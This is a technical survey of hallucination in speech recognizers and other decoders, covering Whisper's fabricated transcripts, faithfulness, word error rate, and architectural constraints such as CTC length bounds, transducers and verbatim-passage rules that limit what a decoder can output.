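# Architectural constraints that prevent models from adding content their source does not contain

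## Fabricated content and how a decoder comes to produce it

Speech recognizers, text scanners, summarizers and question-answering systems turn a source (a recording, image, text or table) into output that should convey what the source contains. They sometimes add material that the source lacks, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Developers can make hallucinations rarer by training a model differently. They can also design the decoder, the part of the system that writes the output, or its output format so that the decoder cannot write certain things. Such a built-in limit is called an architectural constraint.

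Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, can produce words when nobody has spoken. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested it on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a room where nobody is speaking. The correct transcript of each clip is empty, but Whisper produced words for 61.9% of them and some output, even if only a full stop, for all of them. The fabricated words tend to be fluent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on about 300,000 recordings without speech, and the two most common fabricated transcripts were "thank you" and "thanks for watching". Similar text appears after real speech. In one of many examples in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a speaker retelling a fairy tale trailed off at Cinderella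 dancing with the prince, and Whisper's transcript went on to thank the audience for watching.

Koenecke and colleagues tested five competing companies' services on 187 audio segments where Whisper had already failed. None produced anything comparable, so the researchers took this to be a problem of OpenAI's model alone, but segments chosen because Whisper failed on them give little evidence of where the other services fail. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) has since reported that two newer recognizers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each wrote text for about a quarter of a set of noise recordings.

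### Faithful, true and fabricated

Fabricated content is output that nothing in the source supports. An output is faithful when it says only what the source supports, even if the source is wrong. If a speaker calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a faithful transcript repeats the mistake. Changing Sydney to Canberra would make the transcript unfaithful, even though Canberra is the capital.

Fabricated content can therefore be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not mention the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, as did the BBC journalist's own summary. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they are true and improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination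 in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says they could help. But the evidence is against relying on them, since over 90% of the material that the models in the 2020 study added from outside the article was wrong. The stricter standard, which requires all content to come from the source, is also more practical because a designer can tie a decoder's output to the source it is given but not to facts it has no access to.

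Researchers call fabricated content "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if the source never mentions it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document about an earthquake in 2020. Dating the earthquake to 2015 would be an intrinsic error, and adding a flood would be an extrinsic one. A rule that limits a summarizer to words found in the source would keep out an invented name but would still let the summarizer attach the wrong office to a real one. In the Goldsmith example, one model invented a politician called Nigel Goldsmith, while another described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor when he was still a candidate.

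Misrecognition is a different kind of error. When a speech recognizer writes "this guy" for "the sky", the sound of the recording explains the mistake. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, make the same distinction for software that reads text from images. Taking a blurred "e" for a "c" is a recognition error, and writing a plausible word where the page shows no such word is a hallucination. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a badly misheard phrase may look like an invented one.

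### How a decoder writes

Whisper has two main parts. An encoder turns the source into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the recording contains at each moment. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time. A token is a letter, a piece of a word, a whole word or a special marker, such as the marker that ends the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this decoder as "essentially a conditional language model": it predicts the next token from the encoder's vectors and from the tokens it has already written. Write x for the source and y for the output, made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. The probability of the whole output is then a product with one factor per token:

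p(y | x) = product over t of p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

If each word is one token, the probability of the transcript "thank you" has three factors: the probability of "thank" given the recording, the probability of "you" given the recording and "thank", and the probability of the end marker given the recording and both words. When the recording is silent, the correct first token is the end marker, and any other first token begins a fabrication.

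The formula gives probabilities, from which the system must pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A free generator is a model that writes one token at a time in this way and may write any token at any step. Large language models are free generators too, usually with the source in the prompt.

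### Why training cannot bring the probability to zero

At each step the network computes a score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / (sum over all tokens u of exp(z_u))

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so the softmax never gives any word a probability of exactly zero, as Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) point out in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. The probability of a string is the product of these word probabilities, so every finite string that the vocabulary can spell has a positive probability for every source, even a recording of an empty room.

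Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. Suppose that c would be a fabrication and that further training pushes its score down to −10. Its probability falls to about one in 600,000. More training can add zeros after the decimal point, but no finite score removes the token. (A computer may round a minute value to zero. That is an accident of arithmetic, and no designer chose which strings it affects.)

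Greedy decoding can also produce fabricated content. It writes c only when c scores higher than a and b, but the scores depend on learned weights and change with every source, and nothing in the formula prevents c from scoring highest on some untested recording. Zolkepli's experiment used greedy decoding, so a fabricated token scored highest on most of the room-tone clips.

A decoder can also give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Some systems discard all but the highest-scoring tokens before sampling. Peters and colleagues instead replace the softmax with related functions that give low-scoring tokens zero probability. When their model formed the past participle of "draw", only three strings had nonzero probability, and one was "drawed". Both methods exclude tokens based on learned scores, so a fabricated phrase that scores well can still be generated.

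### When the source gives little evidence

The softmax argument shows that fabrication is always possible. It does not explain why it should be common over silence. For that one needs the language prior, which is a model's expectation of which text is likely, independent of the source at hand. Jurafsky and Martin note that an encoder-decoder model learns such an expectation implicitly from the transcripts in its training data. Bayes' rule shows how an ideal predictor would combine it with the source:

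p(next word | earlier words, x) is proportional to p(next word | earlier words) × p(x | earlier words, next word)

The first factor on the right is the prior. The second measures how well each candidate word accounts for the recording. Suppose that after "peanut" the prior favours "butter" over "better" by a thousand to one. A clear recording of "better" might fit that word ten thousand times as well as it fits "butter", so "better" wins by ten to one. If a cough covers the word and the sound fits "better" only twice as well, "butter" wins by five hundred to one. If the sound fits every word equally well, the second factor cancels and only the prior is left. A real network only approximates this rule and does not compute the two factors separately, but it too tends to rely more on the prior when the recording is less informative. Maynez and colleagues expect a similar effect in summarization,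 with a decoder that gets little from the document behaving more like an open-ended language model.

The model's training text then shapes what it writes. Barański and colleagues trace "thanks for watching" and lines crediting subtitle volunteers to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. In a passage that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, Whisper's developers report that early versions guessed at speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many training transcripts included the speaker's name but the audio rarely revealed it. Each invented token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so the model tends to finish an invented sentence once it has begun.

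The prior also affects how models transcribe ordinary speech. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a single word or short phrase with silence in recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks, then measured how far the probability of the original words fell in six speech models. Depending on the model, the probability fell by no more than half for 33% to 49% of the single words it had transcribed correctly. When the models transcribed the edited recordings, they still produced 69% to 96% of the words and phrases with so small a drop, depending on the model and collection. Sailor and colleagues do not conclude that context alone produced them, and traces of a word may remain in the sound of its neighbours. Still, a correct transcript is weak evidence that the model was relying on the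 sound at that point. Filling in a masked word from context can be useful, but a wrong guess produces a fluent fabrication.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a speech recognizer's accuracy is the word error rate. An evaluator aligns the output with a reference transcript, normally one that a person has written, using the fewest changes that turn one into the other. There are three types of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of a reference word, a deletion is a reference word with nothing opposite it, and an insertion error is an output word that matches no word in the reference. Then

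word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

In a recording from Koenecke and colleagues, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The first sentence has two substitutions, "take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut", and no deletions. The second adds nine insertions. The speaker said six words, so the word error rate is (2 + 0 + 9) / 6, or 183%. The rate can exceed 100% because the output can contain any number of extra words while the denominator stays at six. Over silence the denominator is zero and the rate is undefined, so researchers count how often any text appears, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) recommends for audio without speech.

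The number of insertions is only a rough proxy for fabrication, even though all nine insertions in the bread example are fabricated. If a speaker says "send it to Karen", a door slams over the name, and the system writes "send it to accounting", the system has invented the last word, but the alignment counts it as a substitution rather than an insertion. If the speaker says "he went to hospital" and the system writes "he went to the hospital", the harmless "the" counts as an insertion. Writing "can not" for "cannot" counts as one substitution and one insertion, though the system has invented nothing.

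Human judgments confirm that error rates do not reliably show whether a transcript contains fabricated content. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to difficult excerpts from company earnings calls and mark any output with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Fabrications occurred in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%. The annotators also found many mistakes in the reference transcripts. When a reference omits a spoken word, an output that correctly includes it is charged with an insertion error. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested how well several measures separate fabricated from clean transcripts in the same data. When a fabricated transcript is paired with a clean one, the fabricated one has the higher insertion rate about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The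 insertion rate is therefore good enough for rough comparisons between systems, but it does not establish that a given transcript is free of fabrication.

### Three places to act

Developers can intervene in training, in checks on what the model has produced, or in the structure of the decoder.

Training can reduce fabrication by changing the scores. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on non-speech audio and on synthetic speech containing phrases the model tends to fabricate, such as "thank you for watching". The share of room-tone clips for which the model produced words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, which is one clip in 42. On a harder collection of real recordings without voices, it fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% on non-speech audio using a different method. Both methods reduced fabrication substantially but did not eliminate it, as expected from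 the softmax argument.

Checks after generation filter the model's output without changing the model. Barański and colleagues built a list of phrases that Whisper often writes over noise and deleted them from transcripts. They left "thank you" off the list because people say it so often, although it made up about a quarter of the fabricated transcripts they had collected. Trained detectors also misclassify transcripts. The best one that Jasiński and colleagues built caught about two thirds of the fabricated transcripts, and 29% of its alarms were false. A check that applies an exact rule can reject every output that breaks it, but the system then needs something else to return.

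A constraint on the decoder's structure removes options before the decoder selects a token. Ji and colleagues treat such hard restrictions as a separate part of decoding, alongside the scores and the method of picking from them. If a rule bars c in the three-token example, the softmax runs over only a and b and gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The probability of c is exactly zero, even if the network gives c the highest score. The rule also excludes c when c is the right answer, so a designer has to specify exactly which outputs must be impossible before choosing how to rule them out.

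## Stating which outputs must be impossible

Before choosing a constraint, a designer needs a description of everything the system could write. For a source x, the permitted set A(x) contains every output the system can produce under any setting of the network's learned weights. A free generator's permitted set contains every string it can form from its vocabulary, up to any length limit, and is the same for every source. Greedy decoding does not shrink the set, since different weights would make different strings score highest.

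A structural guarantee is a property that every output in A(x) has. It holds for an untrained network as much as for a well-trained one. If H(x, y) equals 1 when output y breaks a rule for source x, and 0 otherwise, the guarantee is

H(x, y) = 0 for every y in A(x)

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. Its system restricts a language model with a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. A second model estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to an accepted string. At the last step, an exact test replaces the estimate and assigns zero probability to any token that would complete a rejected string. Bad estimates can make the text worse, but the system cannot output a rejected string as long as at least one token keeps a positive probability at every step.

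*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee. It limits the probability of a violation across the model's outputs but doesn't rule one out in any particular output. With a limit of 1%, one dosage instruction in a hundred could still be wrong.

### Six properties, from weak to strong

A decoder writes one token at a time, so it can enforce a rule as it writes only if a program can recognize a violation in a partial output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) analyses a similar case, a monitor that watches a program's actions and can stop it before the next one. The paper proves that when a forbidden sequence stays forbidden however it continues, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden.

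The weakest property is a bound on length, which a program enforces by counting symbols. The bound can depend on the source. For example, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a speech recognition method, cannot output more symbols than the recording has time slices. A fixed alphabet is just as easy to enforce, because a program can check each symbol separately.

To tie the order of the output to the input, a system assigns each output word to a place in the source, such as a moment in a recording, and never moves backwards. To check this, a program only has to compare each place with the previous one. The rule does not restrict which word the system writes at each place.

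A designer can also limit the output to words that occur in the source, perhaps with a fixed list of extras such as "the" and "and". A program can check even a half-written word by looking for an allowed word that begins the same way. A stricter rule requires the output to be a verbatim passage from the source. The program then tracks every position in the source where the output so far could end, and allows only the words that follow those positions.

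The strongest property is that the source supports the meaning of the output. Even a perfect judge of meaning could not always check this property on a partial output. Suppose the source says not to take 50 mg of a drug. An output that begins "Taking 50 mg" may look like an error, but it could continue "would go against the instruction". The monitor therefore cannot rely on its assumption that later words never make an earlier phrase acceptable.

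### A dosage instruction at every level

The source in this example is the written instruction "Take 5 mg daily, not 50 mg", which has seven words, counting numbers as words and ignoring punctuation. The table applies each rule with a limit of seven words. Its last column gives the number of permitted outputs, including the empty one, for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

| Rule | Removes | Still permits | Possible outputs |
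|---|---|---|---|
| At most seven words | "Take 5 mg daily, not 50 mg. Thanks for watching." | "Take 5 µg daily" | about 8 × 10^32 |
| English letters, digits and basic punctuation | "Take 5 µg daily" | "Take 5 mcg daily" | slightly fewer |
| One word per place in the source, in order | nothing more | "Take 5 mcg daily" | no further change |
| Only words from the source | "Take 5 mcg daily" | "Take 50 mg daily" | 335,923 |
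| Words from the source, in source order | "Take 50 mg daily" | "Take 50 mg" | 124 |
| One verbatim passage | "Take 50 mg" | "50 mg", given as the dose | 28 |
| Meaning supported by the source | "50 mg", given as the dose | no fabrication | finite, but there is no exact test for counting them |

The alphabet rule excludes the symbol µ, but the system can still write "mcg", another abbreviation for micrograms, and give a thousandth of the right dose. The order rule excludes nothing by itself, because seven places can hold any seven words, but it is useful when combined with the word rule. For example, "Take 50 mg daily" is a tenfold overdose that uses only source words, but the two rules together exclude it because "daily" comes before "50" in the source. They still let the system skip from "Take" straight to "50 mg".

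Counting how often each word occurs would not help much. "Take 5 mg daily, not 50 mg" and "Take 50 mg daily, not 5 mg" contain the same seven words but give opposite instructions. Giving the system a list of extra words it may add also makes fabrication possible again. If the list includes "twice", the system can write "Take 5 mg twice daily".

The verbatim rule must limit how many passages the system may join. If it may join three, it can combine "Take", "50 mg" and "daily" and produce the overdose again. Even a system limited to one passage can choose the wrong one, and "50 mg" is a dangerous answer to a patient who asks how much to take. Summaries made of copied sentences can mislead in a similar way.

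The sets of outputs that the rules permit are not all nested. The word and verbatim rules both exclude "The daily dose is five milligrams", even though the source supports it. These two rules prevent many fabrications because they exclude nearly all rewording.

### Why support is different

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves that a program can decide whether evidence supports an answer if the answer makes a finite number of claims and an algorithm can decide whether each claim follows from the evidence. Looking up a value in a database can meet both conditions. For ordinary sentences, somebody first has to write a program that turns the sentence into claims and another that decides whether those claims follow from the evidence.

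*ProtoMedAgent* (2026) describes a system for writing clinical reports. An extraction function turns each report into separate claims, and the system accepts the report only if the evidence contains all of them. The paper's proof covers only the claims that the function extracts, so the guarantee can depend heavily on that function. A crude function that recorded only amounts would reduce "Take 50 mg daily" to "50 mg". The system would then accept the sentence if the source contained "50 mg", even if the source did not say "daily".

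The practical difficulty is that nobody has defined "support" in ordinary language precisely enough for a program to apply the definition to new sources. Careful readers could disagree about whether "Take 5 mg daily" supports "Take 5 mg every morning". Amer and colleagues also prove a theoretical limit: if a model can produce any string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right verdict. They show that some idealized rules about truth, or about what a program will do when it runs, are undecidable. But they note that outputs of bounded length are an exception, since a finite list of verdicts is enough. A pharmacist, for example, could judge all 28 passages of the dosage instruction in a few minutes.

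Developers can instead use a learned checker, a model trained to judge whether a source supports a sentence. Suppose that 100 of a generator's 1,000 outputs are unsupported. If the checker misses a tenth of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the supported outputs, 10 unsupported and 855 supported outputs get through, so about 1.2% of what users see is unsupported, down from 10%. However, this is a measured rate, which can change with new sources. Building the checker into the decoder guarantees only that the checker accepted each output, and the checker can still accept unsupported ones by mistake.

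*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) measured some of these mistakes. The test used a gate that scores an answer on how consistently the model gives it, how stable it is when the question is reworded, and how many of its content words appear in the supplied text. Ten of the questions came with two contradictory sources, so the correct response was to abstain. The gate accepted answers to seven of the ten from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, partly because one of the sources did contain the answer's words. Instructing the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient stopped these errors, but each model then refused one of the ten answerable questions. The test had only ten questions of each kind and used models that are now old, so it cannot establish a general error rate. Word overlap is a weak check for any model, though, since "Take 50 mg daily" would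 receive a perfect overlap score.

### Coverage

All six properties are prohibitions, so removing outputs from A(x) can never violate them, and a system that always writes nothing satisfies all six. Amer and colleagues note that a guard can similarly stop all forbidden outputs by blocking everything, or preserve all permitted ones by passing everything. A report of a structural guarantee therefore also needs to state the system's coverage, which is the share of the source content the user needs that reaches the output.

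A patient reading the dosage instruction needs the amount, the frequency and the warning. "Take 5 mg daily" gives two of the three, and the empty output gives none. Of the outputs the verbatim rule allows, only the complete instruction, with or without the word "Take", gives all three. Amer and colleagues argue against presuming that exclusions like the missing warning are harmless, because a system may withhold what someone needs to recognize a danger.

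Coverage can be low because the permitted set contains no good output, or because the model does not select the good one. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) helps separate these causes by distinguishing the programs a model is likely to write, the programs that are valid and the programs a constraint allows. The same distinction applies to the dosage instruction. Training cannot help a patient who reads only Spanish, because none of the 28 passages is suitable. If the patient reads English, the right passage is available, and training affects how often the system selects it. A constraint can also exclude the model's most probable wording, such as "The daily dose is 5 mg", and leave only strings that are improbable under the model.

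A speech recognizer that never writes anything gets a perfect score on a collection of silent recordings. An evaluator can detect this failure only by including recordings of speech.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some theoretical work argues that language models are bound to hallucinate. If these arguments applied to every system that produces text, no constraint could provide a useful guarantee, so it matters what each argument assumes.

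Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to training and evaluation. They begin with base models, which have learned only to match the distribution of their training text. Their proof compares writing valid text with the easier task of telling valid statements from random errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid outputs / number of errors) − δ

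The misclassification rate is how often the model gets the easier task wrong when its own probabilities are used to decide the answer. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the outputs it rates as likely and the share of real text those outputs make up. Standard training tends to keep δ small.

Birthdays illustrate the bound because no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

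Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the benchmarks Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they again attribute hallucinations to next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests.

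The 2025 paper describes a system that does not hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The birthday example concerns facts that a model must recall, so it does not apply directly to systems that convey a source, where a clear recording or document supplies the fact. A clear source makes valid outputs easier to tell from errors, which lowers the bound. If a cough covers the word, the bound can rise again. For a property that a program can check exactly, the bound sets no minimum above zero, because the decoder can run the check and give every violation a probability of zero.

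Kalai and colleagues point out that the argument about grading also applies to models that search for documents, since a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing useful. Similarly, if the tests for a system that can only copy passages gave no credit for an empty answer, training would push it to copy something even when the source does not answer the question.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that the cause is the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. They argue that a transformer has to continue whatever text it receives and cannot detect when nothing supports the continuation, so better grading would change the style of its guesses but not stop them. Their earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), states: "There is no option within the architecture to suspend, defer, or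 decline." Their remedy is a separate module that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain when the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

A transformer can decline by writing "I don't know" or by writing the end marker first, so the claim that it cannot is too strong. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves accept that it can learn abstention as a pattern of text. The remaining disagreement is about how reliable such learning can be. Whisper is a transformer, and Zolkepli's retraining removed most, but not all, of its fabrications over room tone.

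They also treat the network and the decoder as one thing. A transformer can be restricted to outputting positions in a document, and its permitted set then contains only passages from that document. Their argument is therefore a reason to distrust unconstrained generators, but not a reason to reject constraints. The module they propose is itself a constraint on what the system may output, and like *ProtoMedAgent*, it depends on turning sentences into claims.

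Karpowicz's impossibility result is about how a model combines partial knowledge from its components, such as attention heads that each pick out different information from the context. Ideally, each component reports its knowledge truthfully, the combination adds no confidence beyond what the components supplied, every component with relevant knowledge takes part, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. In the basic version of the theorem, a model cannot have all four properties when its components compete over a fact they all hold.

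Another version measures the added confidence. Suppose two equally weighted components assign the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their errors, commonly measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, average 1.20. The combined forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, which is 0.51 lower than that average. If both components had assigned 0.5, there would be no difference.

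This excess confidence differs from fabricated content, and Karpowicz says explicitly that the theorem does not show an answer to be false or unsupported. In one worked example, the excess is positive even though a tiny transformer correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox". The components of a system restricted to verbatim passages could disagree at every step without adding any words to the source. Karpowicz discusses a similar design, in which software shows the user retrieved passages unaltered before a language model summarizes them. Retrieval can miss relevant passages, but unsupported links between facts can enter only when the model writes the summary.

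## Tying each output symbol to a place in the input

The order rule, which forbids moving backwards through the source, suits speech recognition because a transcript gives words in the order the speaker said them. Three kinds of decoder enforce this rule: CTC, transducers and hard monotonic attention. They differ in whether they limit output length and whether earlier output can influence later output.

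### One label per frame

*Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced CTC. The encoder turns a recording into T frames, each covering a few hundredths of a second. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every label in its alphabet, such as the letters and the space, and to an extra label, the blank, which means "no output here". Picking one label per frame gives a path of T labels. The software then merges each run of identical labels into one and deletes the blanks.

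*Self-attention networks for connectionist temporal classification in speech recognition* (2019) gives an eight-frame example. With "–" for the blank, the path is

a b – – b b – a

Merging runs gives a b – b – a, and deleting the blanks gives "abba". The order matters because deleting the blanks first would put all three b's side by side, and merging would then give "aba". The blank lets CTC write a double letter. As Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, a path for "hello" needs a blank between the two l's, or it collapses to "helo".

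Many paths collapse to the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(y | x) = sum over paths π that collapse to y of [ p_1(π_1 | x) × p_2(π_2 | x) × … × p_T(π_T | x) ]

Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for "a". The path with two blanks has a probability of 0.36 and gives the empty text. Three paths give "a", with the label on both frames (0.16), only the first (0.24) or only the second (0.24), for a total probability of 0.64. Greedy decoding would pick the blank on both frames and write nothing, although "a" is the more probable output.

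The number of paths grows quickly, and Hannun puts it at about 10^40 for 100 frames and 50 labels without repeats. The computation stays manageable because a program can merge all partial paths that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame. The running time is then proportional to the number of frames times the length of the text (*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, 2026).

### The length bound

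Let U be the number of labels in the output and R the number of places where a label is followed by the same label. Every output label needs at least one frame, and no frame can supply two. Each adjacent repeat needs at least one more frame, for the blank that keeps the two labels apart. Therefore

U + R ≤ T

Conversely, any text that satisfies the inequality has a path with one frame for each label, one blank for each repeat, and blanks on the remaining frames. Since the softmax gives every label a positive probability on every frame, the permitted set A(x) contains exactly the texts that satisfy the inequality.

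In the eight-frame example, "abba" needs at least five frames because it has four labels and one repeat. "Balloon" has seven letters and two double letters, so it needs at least nine frames, and the system cannot write it from eight, whatever its weights. "Thank you" is also impossible because it has nine characters, including the space. "Thanks" needs six frames, so it is still possible.

Descriptions of this limit are often slightly wrong. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, requires only that the text be no longer than the input. In a thread on the library's forum, *Is CTC loss badly defined?*, a user points out that repeats count toward the limit too, and that training on a text that breaks the full bound gives an infinite or undefined loss. An infinite loss is the negative logarithm of a probability of zero. Hannun's formula requires 2r − 1 spare frames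 for r repeats, which is right for one repeat but too many for two. For example, the path a – a b – b produces "aabb" in six frames, but the formula requires seven.

For real recordings the bound is loose. The 2019 self-attention system takes a frame every 10 milliseconds and combines them in threes, leaving one label per 30 milliseconds. Ten seconds of silence allows up to 333 characters. "Thanks for watching" has 19 characters and no adjacent repeats, so it fits into 0.57 seconds. The bound rules out a paragraph of invented text after a short clip, but not a short phrase over a pause.

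The bound also depends only on the recording's duration, so ten seconds of speech and ten seconds of room tone have the same set of permitted outputs. Any difference between their transcripts comes from the learned probabilities.

### No feedback from earlier output

For a given recording, the probabilities for frame 200 don't depend on the labels the system has picked for frames 1 to 199, so the network can compute the probabilities for all frames in parallel. Free generators produce long fabrications partly because each invented word becomes context for the next, and this independence removes that cause.

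CTC also makes errors because it can't make one output letter depend on another. Hannun's example is a speaker who says "triple A", which a transcriber could write as "triple A" or "AAA". Once the first letter is "A", the second should almost certainly be "A" too, but CTC chooses the second without considering the first. Lugosch (2020), in *Sequence-to-sequence learning with Transducers*, gives "I eight food" as a typical mistake for "I ate food".

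A model without feedback can still learn a language prior, because its encoder processes the whole recording and its training transcripts contain the regularities of the language. Lugosch notes that Jasper, a very large CTC network, came close to the best results of its time with greedy decoding alone, and suggests that a network of that size can coordinate its labels well enough to avoid errors like "I eight food". Such a network must have learned something about which words go together.

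Developers often add a separate language model to score candidate texts during the search, which reintroduces feedback. *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) gives an example in which a speaker asks to "play the black eyed peas songs". CTC alone produced "lading to black irpen songs". Adding a language model changed this to "leading to black european songs", so "irpen", which a reader would notice is not a word, became "european", a real word that the speaker never said. The length bound still holds as long as the search works through CTC paths.

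The network can still mislabel any frame. Greedy decoding outputs nothing during silence only if the blank scores highest on every frame. If some letter outscores the blank on one silent frame in a thousand, independently from frame to frame, the chance of outputting nothing over ten seconds of silence (333 frames) is 0.999^333, or about 72%. A more thorough search, which adds up the probabilities of paths that produce the same output, can output something even when the blank scores highest on every frame, as the two-frame example showed.

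Trained networks favour the blank, and *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) describes how it comes to dominate, leaving the other labels as brief spikes. This makes empty output over silence likely, but it is a product of training. The frames share an encoder, so their errors can be related. If the errors were independent, they would produce stray letters far more often than a fluent phrase, because a phrase needs many particular errors in the right order. In a system whose labels are whole words, a single error is enough to add a word.

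### Emitting and advancing

*Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) proposed the transducer, which restores the dependence on earlier output. One network processes the recording and another, the prediction network, processes the labels written so far. At each step the system combines their outputs and computes a softmax over all labels and a "null" symbol. If it picks a label, it writes the label, feeds it to the prediction network and stays on the same frame. If it picks null, it writes nothing and moves to the next frame. It finishes when it moves past the last frame.

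One can draw this as a grid, with the frames from left to right and the number of labels written from bottom to top. Emitting a label is a move up and advancing is a move right. For "CAT" on four frames, one path is: advance, C, A, advance, T, advance, advance. Every path for this word has three moves up and four moves right, and the last move must be an advance, which leaves 20 possible paths. (CTC has seven for the same word and frames.) To find the total probability of a text, let α(t, u) be the probability of having written its first u labels on reaching frame t. The system can arrive there from the left or from below, so

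α(t, u) = α(t−1, u) × null(t−1, u) + α(t, u−1) × emit(t, u−1)

Here null(t, u) is the probability of advancing from that point, and emit(t, u) is the probability of writing the next label of the text there. The recursion starts with α(1, 0) = 1, and the probability of the whole text is α(T, U) × null(T, U).

The grid does not limit the number of moves up. The null output never has a probability of one, so the system can write any number of labels on the same frame. It gives every finite text a positive probability, even when the recording has only one frame. A standard transducer therefore has the same permitted set as a free generator, although it never moves backwards. Graves presented the lack of a limit as an advantage over CTC, because it allows the output to be longer than the input.

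With greedy decoding, the system can loop forever on one frame. While it stays there, the vector from the recording does not change, so only the labels already written can alter the scores. If some label keeps scoring above null, the system keeps writing without processing any more audio. *An Investigation of Monotonic Transducers for Large-Scale Automatic Speech Recognition* calls this "runaway hallucination".

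A developer can limit the output's length by capping the number of labels the decoder emits per frame. If the cap is m, the decoder must move to the next frame after emitting m labels, so an input of T frames can produce at most m × T labels. With a cap of three, eight frames can produce at most 24 labels. A cap set too low would cut off correct output at frames that need more labels than the cap allows.

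Monotonic transducers instead advance by one frame at every step, whether or not they emit a label. The simplest version, MonoRNN-T, satisfies U ≤ T and needs no extra frames for repeats, so it can output "balloon" from eight frames. Another version, CTC-T, uses CTC's merging rule and has the same bound, U + R ≤ T. Both keep the prediction network, so earlier labels still feed back into later predictions. If the prediction network's output were constant, CTC-T would reduce to ordinary CTC.

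The guarantee depends on the decoding procedure. MonoRNN-T's training objective counts only paths that advance at every step, but running the trained network through the standard loop, which treats emitting and advancing as separate steps, would lose the guarantee. The monotonic transducer study used a search adapted to each model.

They also measured how the restriction affects accuracy. On the harder test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, a standard transducer had a word error rate of 7.97% without an external language model. Trained from scratch, CTC-T had 8.39% and MonoRNN-T 8.77%. Starting from the weights of an already trained transducer lowered these rates to 7.66% and 7.78%. The same extra training made the standard transducer worse, so training time alone does not explain the gain. With about 145,000 hours of training audio, the monotonic versions were roughly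 equal to a strong transducer on two test sets and better on a third. The restriction therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least in speech recognition.

### A pointer that only moves forward

Attention weights the places in the input each time the decoder writes a symbol. Soft attention takes a weighted average over all of them, while hard attention uses one place at a time. In hard monotonic attention, a pointer marks that place and can only stay where it is or move forward.

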